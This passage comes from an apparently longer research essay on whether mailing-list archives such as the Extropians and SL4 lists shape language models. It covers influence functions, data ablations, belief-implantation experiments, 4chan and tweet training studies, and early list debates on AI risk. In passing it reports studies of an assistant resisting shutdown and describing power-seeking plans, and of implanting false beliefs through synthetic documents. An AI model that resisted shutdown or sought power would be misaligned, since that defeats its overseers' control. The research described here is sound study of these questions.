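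The charity could also limit access to account holders, or to historians who agree not to name members. This would preserve the full text for people with a serious reason to read it, but would shut out a newly diagnosed patient who finds the list through a search engine.

The charity could instead leave the archive open to readers and refuse its use for training. It could say so on the site, block AI crawlers in robots.txt and add a puzzle like kernel.org's. A crawler can ignore the notice and robots.txt, but refusal carries some weight in Europe. In its draft, the EDPB tells developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, and reasons that people who post on a site that forbids AI training cannot reasonably expect their posts to be used for it.

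The best arrangement for Visser would be to replace her name with a pseudonym and refuse permission to train models on her post. A pseudonym alone would leave her medical history available to any developer, but she would still need one because refusing training would do nothing about the parent who found her post. Archivists would lose very little, since their case depends on people being able to read the thread, and a historian of epilepsy doesn't need a language model trained on it.

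## What it would take to show that an archive changed a model

Keeping Visser's list out of training would stop a model from repeating its members' posts. Whether it would also make the model behave differently is a separate question, and a harder one to answer. Suppose someone claims that a chatbot speaks well of cryonics because its developer trained it on Ruth Lindgren's list. The claim has four premises:

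1. The list's messages were in the training data.
2. There were enough of them to affect the model.
3. They changed the model's dispositions, and did not only teach it what the members thought.
4. The change survived post-training.

### Where the claim could fail

A chatbot that can reproduce a mailing list's arguments may not have learned them there, because the same arguments also appear in books, magazines and blogs. A filter may have removed the list's messages from the training data, and closed laboratories don't disclose enough for anyone to check.

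Even if the training data included the archive's messages, they may have been too rare to matter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 1.28 million invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less. At 40%, it got about 80% of the facts right. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model still recalled almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 200 times. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces prediction error most.

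No mailing list comes near 30% of a training corpus, but the threshold falls as models grow, and large models learn rare facts. Gu and colleagues also found that models learned more when the same share of the mixture covered fewer people, each more often. An argument that list members repeated for years could therefore affect a model even if a remark made once does not. The experiment measured recall of facts, and opinions or habits of argument may have different thresholds.

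Post-training could then undo the change. A developer who trains an assistant to give cautious medical and financial advice may unintentionally remove any leaning towards cryonics. Some evidence suggests that traits from pretraining last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions appeared very early in pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished assistant. But each stage of post-training changed how the traits were expressed, and the study did not establish which pretraining data had formed them.

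Results from one model may not hold for another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how strongly a persona's country affected answers when the persona also had a preference relevant to the question with how strongly it did when the preference was irrelevant. Training lowered the country's relative influence in three models, raised it in one and had no clear effect in two.

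### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can check whether a message is in it. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large datasets, sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so it can find a phrase without scanning the whole dataset. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on Infini-gram to compare a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest passages that match word for word, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each.

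A match shows that the text was in the data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as a cause of the answer, since the model might have produced the same words without it.

The lack of a match proves little, especially for email. OLMoTrace's matches cannot cross a line break, so a message wrapped at 72 characters can match only one line at a time. Rewording also defeats the search. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens after variables were renamed. The search would also find no match if a model had learned a list's opinions but expressed them in its own words.

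### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions are a way to estimate how a model would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, *z* is the training document, and *f* is the quantity to be explained, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document. ∇ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. The raised T transposes the first gradient from a column to a row, so that the terms multiply to a single number. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives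 a document more effect where that curve is shallow.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and raising it lowers the error on Lindgren's post (∇*L* = −2) and makes a pro-cryonics answer more likely (∇*f* = 3). If *H* is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × −2 = 1.5. Adding one more copy of the post to a dataset of a million documents would then raise the answer's log-probability by about 1.5 millionths.

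Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used an approximation of this formula on models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a response in which an early AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", and one of them was about Anglican bishops in colonial America.

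Two further prompts led the assistant to describe a ruthless plan for making paperclips and a goal of acquiring power. For the larger model, the most influential texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was imitating, at a fairly abstract level, descriptions of how such systems behave.

The results are suggestive, but they don't show that removing those texts would have changed the answers. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculation used the model before fine-tuning. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the training data. The method estimates small changes around the finished model, so it can miss larger reorganisations during training. Influence was spread over many texts, so a mailing list could matter as a whole even if none of its posts ranked highly.

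In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One of their explanations is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead suppressed particular tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. The scores contained useful information, but removing whole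 documents was the wrong way to use it. Someone who ranked a mailing list's posts by influence could make the same mistake by removing whole posts.

### Removing or adding the archive

An ablation directly tests whether an archive changed a model. Researchers train one model with the archive and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the two. They can also upsample the archive, which makes a weak effect easier to detect but shows only what happens when a model trains on the archive more heavily.

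Researchers can train a finished base model further on the archive, which takes less compute than pretraining a new one. If the model's behaviour changes, this shows that list mail can change a model, but not that it did so in ordinary pretraining, where the messages would have appeared earlier and been mixed with other data.

Questioning a finished model requires the fewest resources of these methods, and is the only one available to most people outside the laboratories. It can reveal a disposition but not where it came from.

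### Imitation is not agreement

A chatbot that writes like a 1990s transhumanist at a user's request is showing knowledge, not agreement. A base model's output can be misleading in the same way even when nobody has asked for a particular style. Given the header of a message to Lindgren's list, a base model will probably continue with a defence of cryonics, since that is what usually followed such headers, but it may attack cryonics if given the header of a sceptics' newsgroup. Tests of a model's own leaning therefore have to leave out names, dates and formatting that point to a community.

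A model can also bring up a subject without taking a side. *Believe It or Not* implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents, and found that the models tended to mention those facts in answers to unrelated questions. Preventing this required marking the documents and mixing in ordinary web pages. If a chatbot raises cryonics whenever someone asks about wills, training may have made the subject prominent without making the model favour it.

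### Tests of belief

A model disposed to favour cryonics should still favour it when the question is reworded and when nobody mentions futurists. It should do so both as a default assistant with no instructions and when told to act as a nurse or an accountant. The belief should also affect choices with consequences. A researcher could ask the model to budget $60,000 for a dying man's family and see whether it sets aside money for cryonic storage. The researcher could then argue against the choice and see whether the model abandons it.

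The tests in *Believe It or Not* follow this pattern. In one case, the researchers trained a model on documents written as if bakers cooked cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They asked it to write software for an oven and to estimate bakeries' maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. They told it that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. They also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to check whether it represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

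In tests of 24 false facts, beliefs implanted by training usually affected how models did related tasks, and models usually kept them when challenged. Beliefs that came only from a prompt also affected related tasks, but models often abandoned them under challenge. More time to reason made little difference to trained-in beliefs. Training was less effective at implanting implausible claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

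Pushing back on a model's claims is one way to tell whether it holds a belief or is playing a role. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept facts supplied in a prompt. This produced stronger beliefs than prompting an ordinary model did, but they gave way to push-back more easily than beliefs trained in directly.

Mailing list posts differ from the documents in most of these experiments. For each false fact, *Believe It or Not* used 40,000 documents that all supported it, whereas Lindgren's list also contains Pete Kowal's objections. The paper tested isolated facts, and acknowledges that larger systems of belief and values may behave differently. List members also tend to react to things more than state facts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) is closer in this respect.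 On 60 test items outside the levels used in training, six models' answers shifted by between 14 and 23 points. The shift was about as large without the items most similar to the training text.

### The closest existing studies

No known published experiment isolates the effect of mailing list or Usenet text on a language model's dispositions. Several projects have used such text, or similar text, without making the comparison needed to isolate its effect.

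The closest example is *GPT-Usenet-4*, a hobbyist's model trained on 8 GB of Usenet posts and 6 GB of bulletin board posts, books and other documents. Its developer published no test results and no comparison model trained without the Usenet posts. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) offers 90 million Italian Usenet messages and 470 million forum messages as possible pretraining data, but it doesn't describe a model trained on them.

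Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came close to the right method in *RegMix*. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of the Pile, whose sources include the Enron emails and Ubuntu chat. To find the best mixture, they measured prediction error and scores on standard benchmarks, but not changes in character or opinion. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) has a similar gap. After researchers made a 1.3-billion-parameter model forget some Enron text, its average score on nine benchmarks fell only from 49.8% to 49.2%, but this doesn't show whether its manner changed.

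In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) trained existing models further on developers' writing from GitHub, Stack Overflow, the issue tracker Jira and research paper abstracts. The models' understanding of such writing improved slightly at best. The corpus contained no mailing lists. It also left out comments, because they were short and hard to assess for quality, and so lacked much of the back-and-forth that makes a list distinctive.

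Cost is one reason for the gap. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified documents linked to features inside a model that produce misaligned behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this link does not establish a cause, and that adding or filtering the documents during training was beyond the project's budget.

### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would train several versions of a model that differ only in a small part of their data. The table assumes 100 billion tokens of training for each version and a collection of list mail that makes up 0.1% of it.

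| Version | Text that differs | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No archives | Ordinary web pages fill the space | The model would have behaved this way anyway |
| Archives | 100 million tokens of list mail | (the version under test) |
| Matched text | 100 million tokens of essays and articles on the same topics, cut to similar lengths | Any text on these topics would have had the same effect |
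| Upsampled archives | The same list mail 20 times over | The normal amount was too small for an effect to show |
| Upsampled matched text | The same essays and articles 20 times over | Repeating any text on these topics would have had the same effect |

The researchers would have to remove the lists' messages from the rest of the data too, including mirrors and quotations on other sites. Otherwise the model without the archives would still train on some of those messages. They could use an infini-gram search to check for exact copies.

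Researchers would also need to train each version several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Suppose five models trained without the archives recommend cryonics in 8% to 14% of test conversations. A rate of 13% from one model trained with them would not show that the archives had an effect. The researchers should also choose their tests in advance. If they compared 200 opinions and accepted any difference with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance, they would expect about ten false positives even if the archives had no effect.

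Researchers should run the belief tests on every model before and after the same post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of 32 cognitive biases, used a method called cross-tuning that would be a useful addition. It took models with different biases and fine-tuned each on the other's instruction data. A bias probably comes from pretraining if it stays with the base model, and from fine-tuning if it moves with the instruction data. Here, researchers would put each model, whether trained with or without archives, through two different kinds of post-training.

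If the models trained on archives and those trained on matched text both favoured cryonics more than the baseline did, the subject matter would explain the difference. If only the models trained on archives did, the cause would be something about the lists, but the experiment would not show whether it was the members' opinions, their way of arguing, the layout of email or something else. An effect that appeared only with upsampling would concern developers who repeat small sources more than those who don't. If the difference vanished in post-training, the archives would have changed the base model but not the finished model.

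Training five versions with five seeds each would produce 25 models. Peña and Herbold use the usual estimate that training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens calculations. At 1 billion parameters per model, all 25 would need about 1.5 × 10²² calculations, or 6% of what it takes to train one 7-billion-parameter model on the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3. A well-funded university group could probably afford that.

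It is less certain whether small models are good enough. In the RegMix experiments, models with 1 million parameters predicted almost perfectly how data mixtures would rank for models a thousand times larger, but that ranking was by prediction error on web pages. Gu and colleagues found that a small model may learn nothing from a source that a larger one learns well, and they warn against relying on small models to judge small sources. A clear effect at 1 billion parameters would therefore be strong evidence that list mail can change a model, but finding no effect would be only weak evidence about the much larger models that people use. The most useful next step would be to repeat only the versions with and without archives at 7 billion parameters.

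## Evidence on personality and reasoning style from discussion text

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest evidence comes from models trained on web forums, an anonymous message board, tweets and developers' conversations. Most of this text differs from list mail in tone, length or purpose. The evidence about how models reason is stronger than the evidence about their personality.

### Forum text compared with other web text

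*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on different registers of web text. A register is a type of writing tied to a situation, such as a recipe, a news report or a forum thread. The researchers used a classifier to sort a large English web corpus by register, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using about 100 billion tokens per model. Each model's score was its average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

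The model trained only on interactive discussion, a register made up of discussion forums, scored 43.1%, compared with 45.7% for a model trained on the unsorted corpus. The discussion model scored higher than models trained on news (41.8%) or advertising and commercial pages (39.3%), but lower than those trained on how-to instructions or opinion pieces (both 44.7%).

Discussion also seemed to weaken a good mixture. The best mixture combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, and scored 47.5%. Adding narrative text lowered the score to 47.2%, and adding discussion as well lowered it to 46.4%. But discussion then took up a sixth of the training text, and the score may have fallen only because it displaced material that had done better. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so a difference of less than a point could be chance.

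Forum threads are fairly close to mailing list threads, although the classifier might have labelled a long list argument as opinion, a category that helped the models. The main limitation is that the benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, so a model could become ruder, more patient or more argumentative without any change in its score. The result may still affect how much list mail models train on, because developers who choose data by benchmarks like these have a reason to use less discussion text.

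### Adding 4chan to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a much more hostile source, 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which is filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

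They then gave the models prompts about minorities and other groups, and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data, before and after several methods of reducing their toxicity. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes.

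| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity without 4chan | Toxicity with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. After preference tuning, toxicity was lowest with 15% 4chan data and began to rise again at 20%.

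Like mailing lists, 4chan has threads and replies, but its posters are anonymous and abuse is normal there. On most mailing lists, people sign their messages and have to work with one another afterwards. No single list would make up a tenth of a training corpus. The experiment is therefore most useful as an extreme case. If a model trained on this much abuse can still become less toxic after treatment, a few angry mailing list threads are unlikely to make a finished assistant abusive.

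### Further training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, asked whether trivial social media posts damage models that have already been post-trained. They trained four small models further on tweets, then gave them a short round of instruction training. In the main comparison, "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

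When asked to think step by step, Llama 3 8B answered 72.1% of a set of school science questions correctly after training on the control tweets, but only 57.2% after training on the junk. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of junk rose. In about 75% of its failures, the junk-trained model gave an answer without any reasoning, so the training had changed its reasoning style as well as its accuracy.

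Short text explains some of the decline. A model trained on short tweets, whether popular or not, answered about 65% of the questions correctly and skipped reasoning in 30% of its failures. The researchers tried to repair the junk-trained model with ten times as much instruction training, but it remained 17.3 points below the original.

Xing and colleagues' own checks suggest that junk was not the only cause. The original Llama model scored 77.2%, and further training on ordinary web text from C4 instead of tweets reduced this to 66.6%, a drop about half as large as the one caused by junk. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value shrank the gap between junk and control on a test of long documents from 18.7 points to 4.3. A 70-billion-parameter model also lost five points on the science questions after training on junk, but the researchers compared it only with the original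 model, so any further training might have had that effect.

The evidence on personality is much weaker. The researchers used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test about what the model would do in everyday situations, and converted its choices into trait scores from 0 to 100. The table shows two of the traits.

| Model | Psychopathy: original, control, junk | Narcissism: original, control, junk |
|---|---|---|
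| Llama 3 8B | 2.2, 39.7, 75.7 | 33.5, 21.9, 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5, 0.3, 1.1 | 9.8, 14.2, 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5, 4.4, 12.2 | 20.0, 19.9, 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5, 0.8, 2.1 | 27.4, 12.0, 19.9 |

Llama's psychopathy score reached 75.7 after training on junk, but the long, unpopular tweets alone raised it from 2.2 to 39.7. Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed, and Qwen3 4B had lower scores after training on junk than before. Anyone who tested only Llama would therefore greatly overestimate how reliably tweets alter personality scores. Llama's score also did not rise steadily with the amount of junk. It was 39.3 with 20% junk, 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%.

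Some researchers doubt that such scores measure anything stable. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that prompt wording can affect personality results more than the model's parameters do, and that models' personality profiles differ greatly from people's. Xing and colleagues reply that TRAIT uses decisions in concrete situations instead of self-descriptions, and that its developers found it robust to changes in wording. This defence is reasonable, but choosing a callous option in a quiz is different from treating a user callously. Testing how the models respond to a recently bereaved user would be more convincing.

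Popular tweets are a poor match for mailing list messages. The Usenet posts described earlier averaged 253 tokens, more than eight times the limit for a junk tweet, and email lists don't normally count likes. One-line replies such as "me too" resemble junk tweets only in length. The study is relevant to lists mostly because it shows that the form of a text, as well as its content, can affect whether a model writes out its reasoning.

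### Partisan news and forums

A related earlier paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), examined how partisan news and forum posts in pretraining affected models' political positions on social and economic questions. It then compared how well models with different leanings detected hate speech and misinformation. The models' classifications could differ depending on which group a hateful post attacked or which source published a false story.

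The paper also warned that even a collection of civil and varied opinions can cause such unfairness if one side is slightly overrepresented. This applies to mailing lists, whose members often share an outlook and argue politely within it. A filter that removes abuse would leave that imbalance in place.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the same connection in the training data of open models. They classified the political leaning of sampled documents and compared the stances in them with those in the models' answers. All the datasets leaned left, and pretraining data contained more political material than post-training data. The stances in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers. This correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

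This evidence reflects how developers build models more closely than a small experiment with one unusual source does, but it is correlational, so it can't be used to identify which documents affected the models' behaviour.

### Technical lists

The Linux kernel mailing list has a reputation for harshness. *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021) examined 1,545 of its emails about rejected patches for uncivil comments and their causes and consequences. It cites earlier research that found that developers often used harsh language to reject a patch even when their reasons were purely technical, and that more than 66% of submitted patches were rejected. The researchers chose rejected patches because conflict was more likely there, so their sample would overstate the level of incivility on the list as a whole.

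The rudest of these emails may be among the least likely to reach a model, because C4 excludes pages that contain obscene words or curly brackets, and an angry rejection of C code could easily contain both.

Models trained on such archives, including GPT-Usenet-4, lack public tests, but there is enough text for an experiment. If the Italian Usenet messages in *Testimole-Conversational* are of average length, they contain nearly 5 billion words. Repeating the 4chan experiment with 10% Usenet text would take only about 2.2 billion tokens.

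The closest experiment on personality used other conversations between technical people. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained copies of Llama 3 8B on eleven mixtures of text, using about 69 million tokens from each source. They then gave every copy a 1,000-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, scored from 1 to 5. One mixture combined GitHub with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Another combined Stack Exchange, the Hacker News forum and the Enron emails.

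After training on GitHub and Stack Exchange, the model's agreeableness score fell from 3.07 to 2.88, and its extraversion score from 3.33 to 2.91. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way people on technical forums use "you" to correct each other, but their other results make that explanation doubtful. Court documents, which are much more formal, lowered agreeableness slightly more, to 2.86. Extraversion fell with all eleven mixtures, so further training of almost any kind may lower it. The mixture that included Enron's emails left agreeableness almost unchanged, at 3.08.

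The questionnaire may not have measured much. A model that picked among five answers at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, as one would expect if it had little consistent personality to change.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that suppressing social traits helps a model reason, and their main example is the model trained on GitHub and Stack Exchange. That model did better than many of the other variants, but it scored below the original model in all seven subject groups of the harder of their two exams. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that training on blunt technical conversation makes a model disagreeable or better at reasoning.

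### Could quoting and rebuttal teach a way of reasoning?

In her first email, Ruth Lindgren put each answer directly below the objection it addressed. To predict what she would write next, a model must identify the claim she is answering and work out what would count as a reply. A long thread can contain dozens of such examples. With enough of them, a model might learn to divide any argument into separate claims, accept the sound ones and rebut the rest. None of the experiments above tests this hypothesis.

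The tweet experiment offers some indirect support, because it suggests that the form of training text can change how a model reasons. But models can also learn point-by-point argument from court judgments, peer reviews and worked exam answers, and reinforcement learning on difficult problems probably has far more influence on how a current model reasons. Many list members also don't reply point by point. They write a line or two above the whole previous message, and original prose made up only 11% of the lines in Bevendorff and colleagues' sample.

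The layout would also have to survive the conversion of web pages into training text. The angle bracket that marks a quotation in email also marks one in Markdown, a common plain-text format. Freeburg (2026) reports in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the developers of Llama 3 removed all Markdown markers from their web data because they found the markers harmed performance. A program that did this to list mail could delete the quotation brackets too.

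Losing the brackets might matter less than it seems. In Freeburg's tests of five base models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, deleting a heading made the prose after it harder to predict, but writing the heading in a different notation made no difference. By analogy, a line such as "Pete Kowal wrote:" might give a model more information than the brackets do. The analogy is weakest for point-by-point replies, where that line usually appears once at the top and only the brackets mark each later change of speaker.

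A direct test would train copies of one model on the same replies in three layouts. The first would keep each quotation above its answer, the second would remove the quotations, and the third would shuffle them so that every answer followed the wrong claim. Researchers could then ask each model to comment on a letter about beekeeping that makes five claims, three of them false. The test would also include repeated runs and a comparison text.

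If the hypothesis is correct, the first model should address more of the claims than the other models do, rejecting the three false ones and accepting the two true ones, even though the letter contains no quotations and the lists never discussed bees. This advantage should remain after post-training.

Several results would count against the hypothesis. If shuffled quotations worked just as well, the model would have benefited from the members' prose rather than from seeing claims matched with answers. If the advantage appeared only when the letter looked like an email, the model would have learned a format. If question-and-answer pages had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to mailing lists. And if the model disputed all five claims, it would have learned to contradict people, a real risk when members reply mainly to disagree.

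### Why a hostile source need not produce a hostile assistant

Suppose a kernel developer writes, "This is garbage. You never free the buffer on line 40." A model trained on this message can learn both what contempt sounds like and how to spot a memory leak. Post-training can then reward answers that point out the leak politely. Training on many insults may make the model better at recognising them, and therefore easier to train not to produce them.

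Li and colleagues explain this in terms of directions in the model's internal activity. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some must share. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is an arrow of length 1 that points in a concept's direction. If the arrows for insults and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, steering the model 10 units away from insults also moves it 8 units away from informal speech, so it becomes stiff as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.1, the same steering moves it only 1 unit away from informal speech.

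In a very small artificial model, the researchers found that a rare concept became less entangled as they added examples of it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, they trained probes to detect toxic text. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it. The difference is small, but the most accurate probes, which steering relies on, also improved.

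Some traits may also take longer to learn than others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that researchers could steer a model towards sycophancy, or excessive flattery, after 210 billion tokens of pretraining. Steering towards "evil" did not work consistently until 2.9 trillion tokens. If a model needs more examples to represent hostile traits clearly, removing most hostile text could leave developers with a less clear representation to steer.

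Post-training can weaken other unpleasant traits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which varied how models' training data portrayed AI, found that post-training removed most of the resulting differences in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Psychopathy scores remained higher in some models, but the results were inconclusive.

This argument fails if developers don't train the hostility away. The untreated model with 10% 4chan was the most toxic in the table, and anyone who downloads a base model gets it untreated. Even treated models can still give harmful answers when attacked. Li and colleagues tested theirs with 200 prompts designed to force such answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on 4chan, compared with 46% for the model trained without it.

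Developers are also unlikely to remove a trait they don't measure. An automatic toxicity rating will catch a slur, but may miss a remark like "as anyone who had read the manual would know", a refusal to concede a point, or a reply that treats a beginner's question as an insult. The political stances that Ceron and colleagues studied show that a leaning can persist when post-training doesn't target it.

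A habit of reasoning may be harder to correct than a rude tone. Instruction training did not fully restore the reasoning of the model trained on junk tweets, even with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk training had used. If a model learned from list mail to attack the weakest sentence in an argument and ignore the rest, post-training could make its answers polite without removing that habit.

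## What the Extropians and SL4 lists said about AI risk, and how much of it there is

A model could learn the habit of attacking weak sentences from almost any argumentative mailing list. Detailed views about dangerous AI are rarer in old email, but members of the Extropians list and SL4 argued about the subject for years, and several of them later shaped the public debate. If mailing list text has influenced model outputs about AI risk, these two archives are the obvious places to look for the source.

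### Who ran the lists and who wrote to them

The Extropians list opened in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose president in the 1990s was the philosopher Max More. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a tool for browsing the archive, names some of the best-known members, including the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Julian Assange.

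The list was once open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else, as Harvey Newstrom reminded Yudkowsky in June 1999. Newstrom also thought that nobody had archived the early years, but More replied that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. Muehlhauser (2012) explains in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about the subject, that subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private. Yet the web archive includes posts from 1996 and 1997, whose authors may have thought they were writing only to other subscribers.

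According to Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE*, the institute closed in 2006, when its board declared that it had achieved its goals. Its successor list, extropy-chat, was still active in November 2025, when Clark (2025), in *When will the singularity happen?*, told subscribers that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions were too conservative.

Yudkowsky started SL4 in February 2000 for people who already took superhuman AI seriously. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it usually gave advanced topics priority over going over the basics again. According to SL4's chat page, there was considerable overlap with the people in the Extropy Institute's chat room, so the two archives are not independent samples of opinion.

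### How soon, and how fast

The early arguments were mostly about the singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Many list members wanted the singularity to happen. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), Yudkowsky told someone who had praised nanotechnology in a magazine that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful. In *Singularity mailing list* (1998), Den Otter proposed that members watch the relevant technologies and get rich enough to set up their own research facility. *LIST*, the 1999 announcement of a separate list for "Singularitarians", said they aimed to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible".

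Other members doubted that anyone had made a case for such rapid change. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that the debate then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, while a century of faster calculating machines had barely affected the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to make a difference. If they gained good problem-solving methods and billions of times humanity's total computing power, he argued, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if total computing power set the pace of growth, the economy might double every two years, which was perhaps too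 slow for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was most likely. He thought the next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage such complex software. Hanson gave up on the debate after concluding that Vinge's concept of a singularity meant little more than big changes once superhuman minds arrive.

### The turn to "Friendly AI"

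Enthusiasm for building superintelligence quickly made most sense to people who expected it to be kind. Yudkowsky had been one of them, but in December 2004 he told SL4 that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was arguing that developers had to design AI to be benevolent. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, a doubter objected that nobody gives a three-year-old the controls to nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky replied that there was no choice, and that developers had to get it right the first time. He proposed an AI that would want to be humanity's friend and would therefore correct its programmers' mistakes. In April 2001 he sent the list a draft of a long text on how to build one. The institute he worked for, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it that June as *Creating Friendly AI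 1.0*.

List members attacked the proposal from several directions:

- Eugene Leitl thought that any AI worth having would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky answered that Gandhi was neither docile nor controllable, but was altruistic.
- Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system, seemed to expect a friendly machine to grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him either that the change would be very fast or that it was wise to prepare for that.
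- Goertzel, in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, also suspected that the first AIs able to reproduce would want friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still be true of the 99th generation.
- The writer Damien Broderick predicted that mainstream AI researchers would find the worry premature, like fitting a buggy with a windshield for supersonic travel. It was not Broderick's own view. Yudkowsky said that things would change the day somebody built a self-improving buggy.

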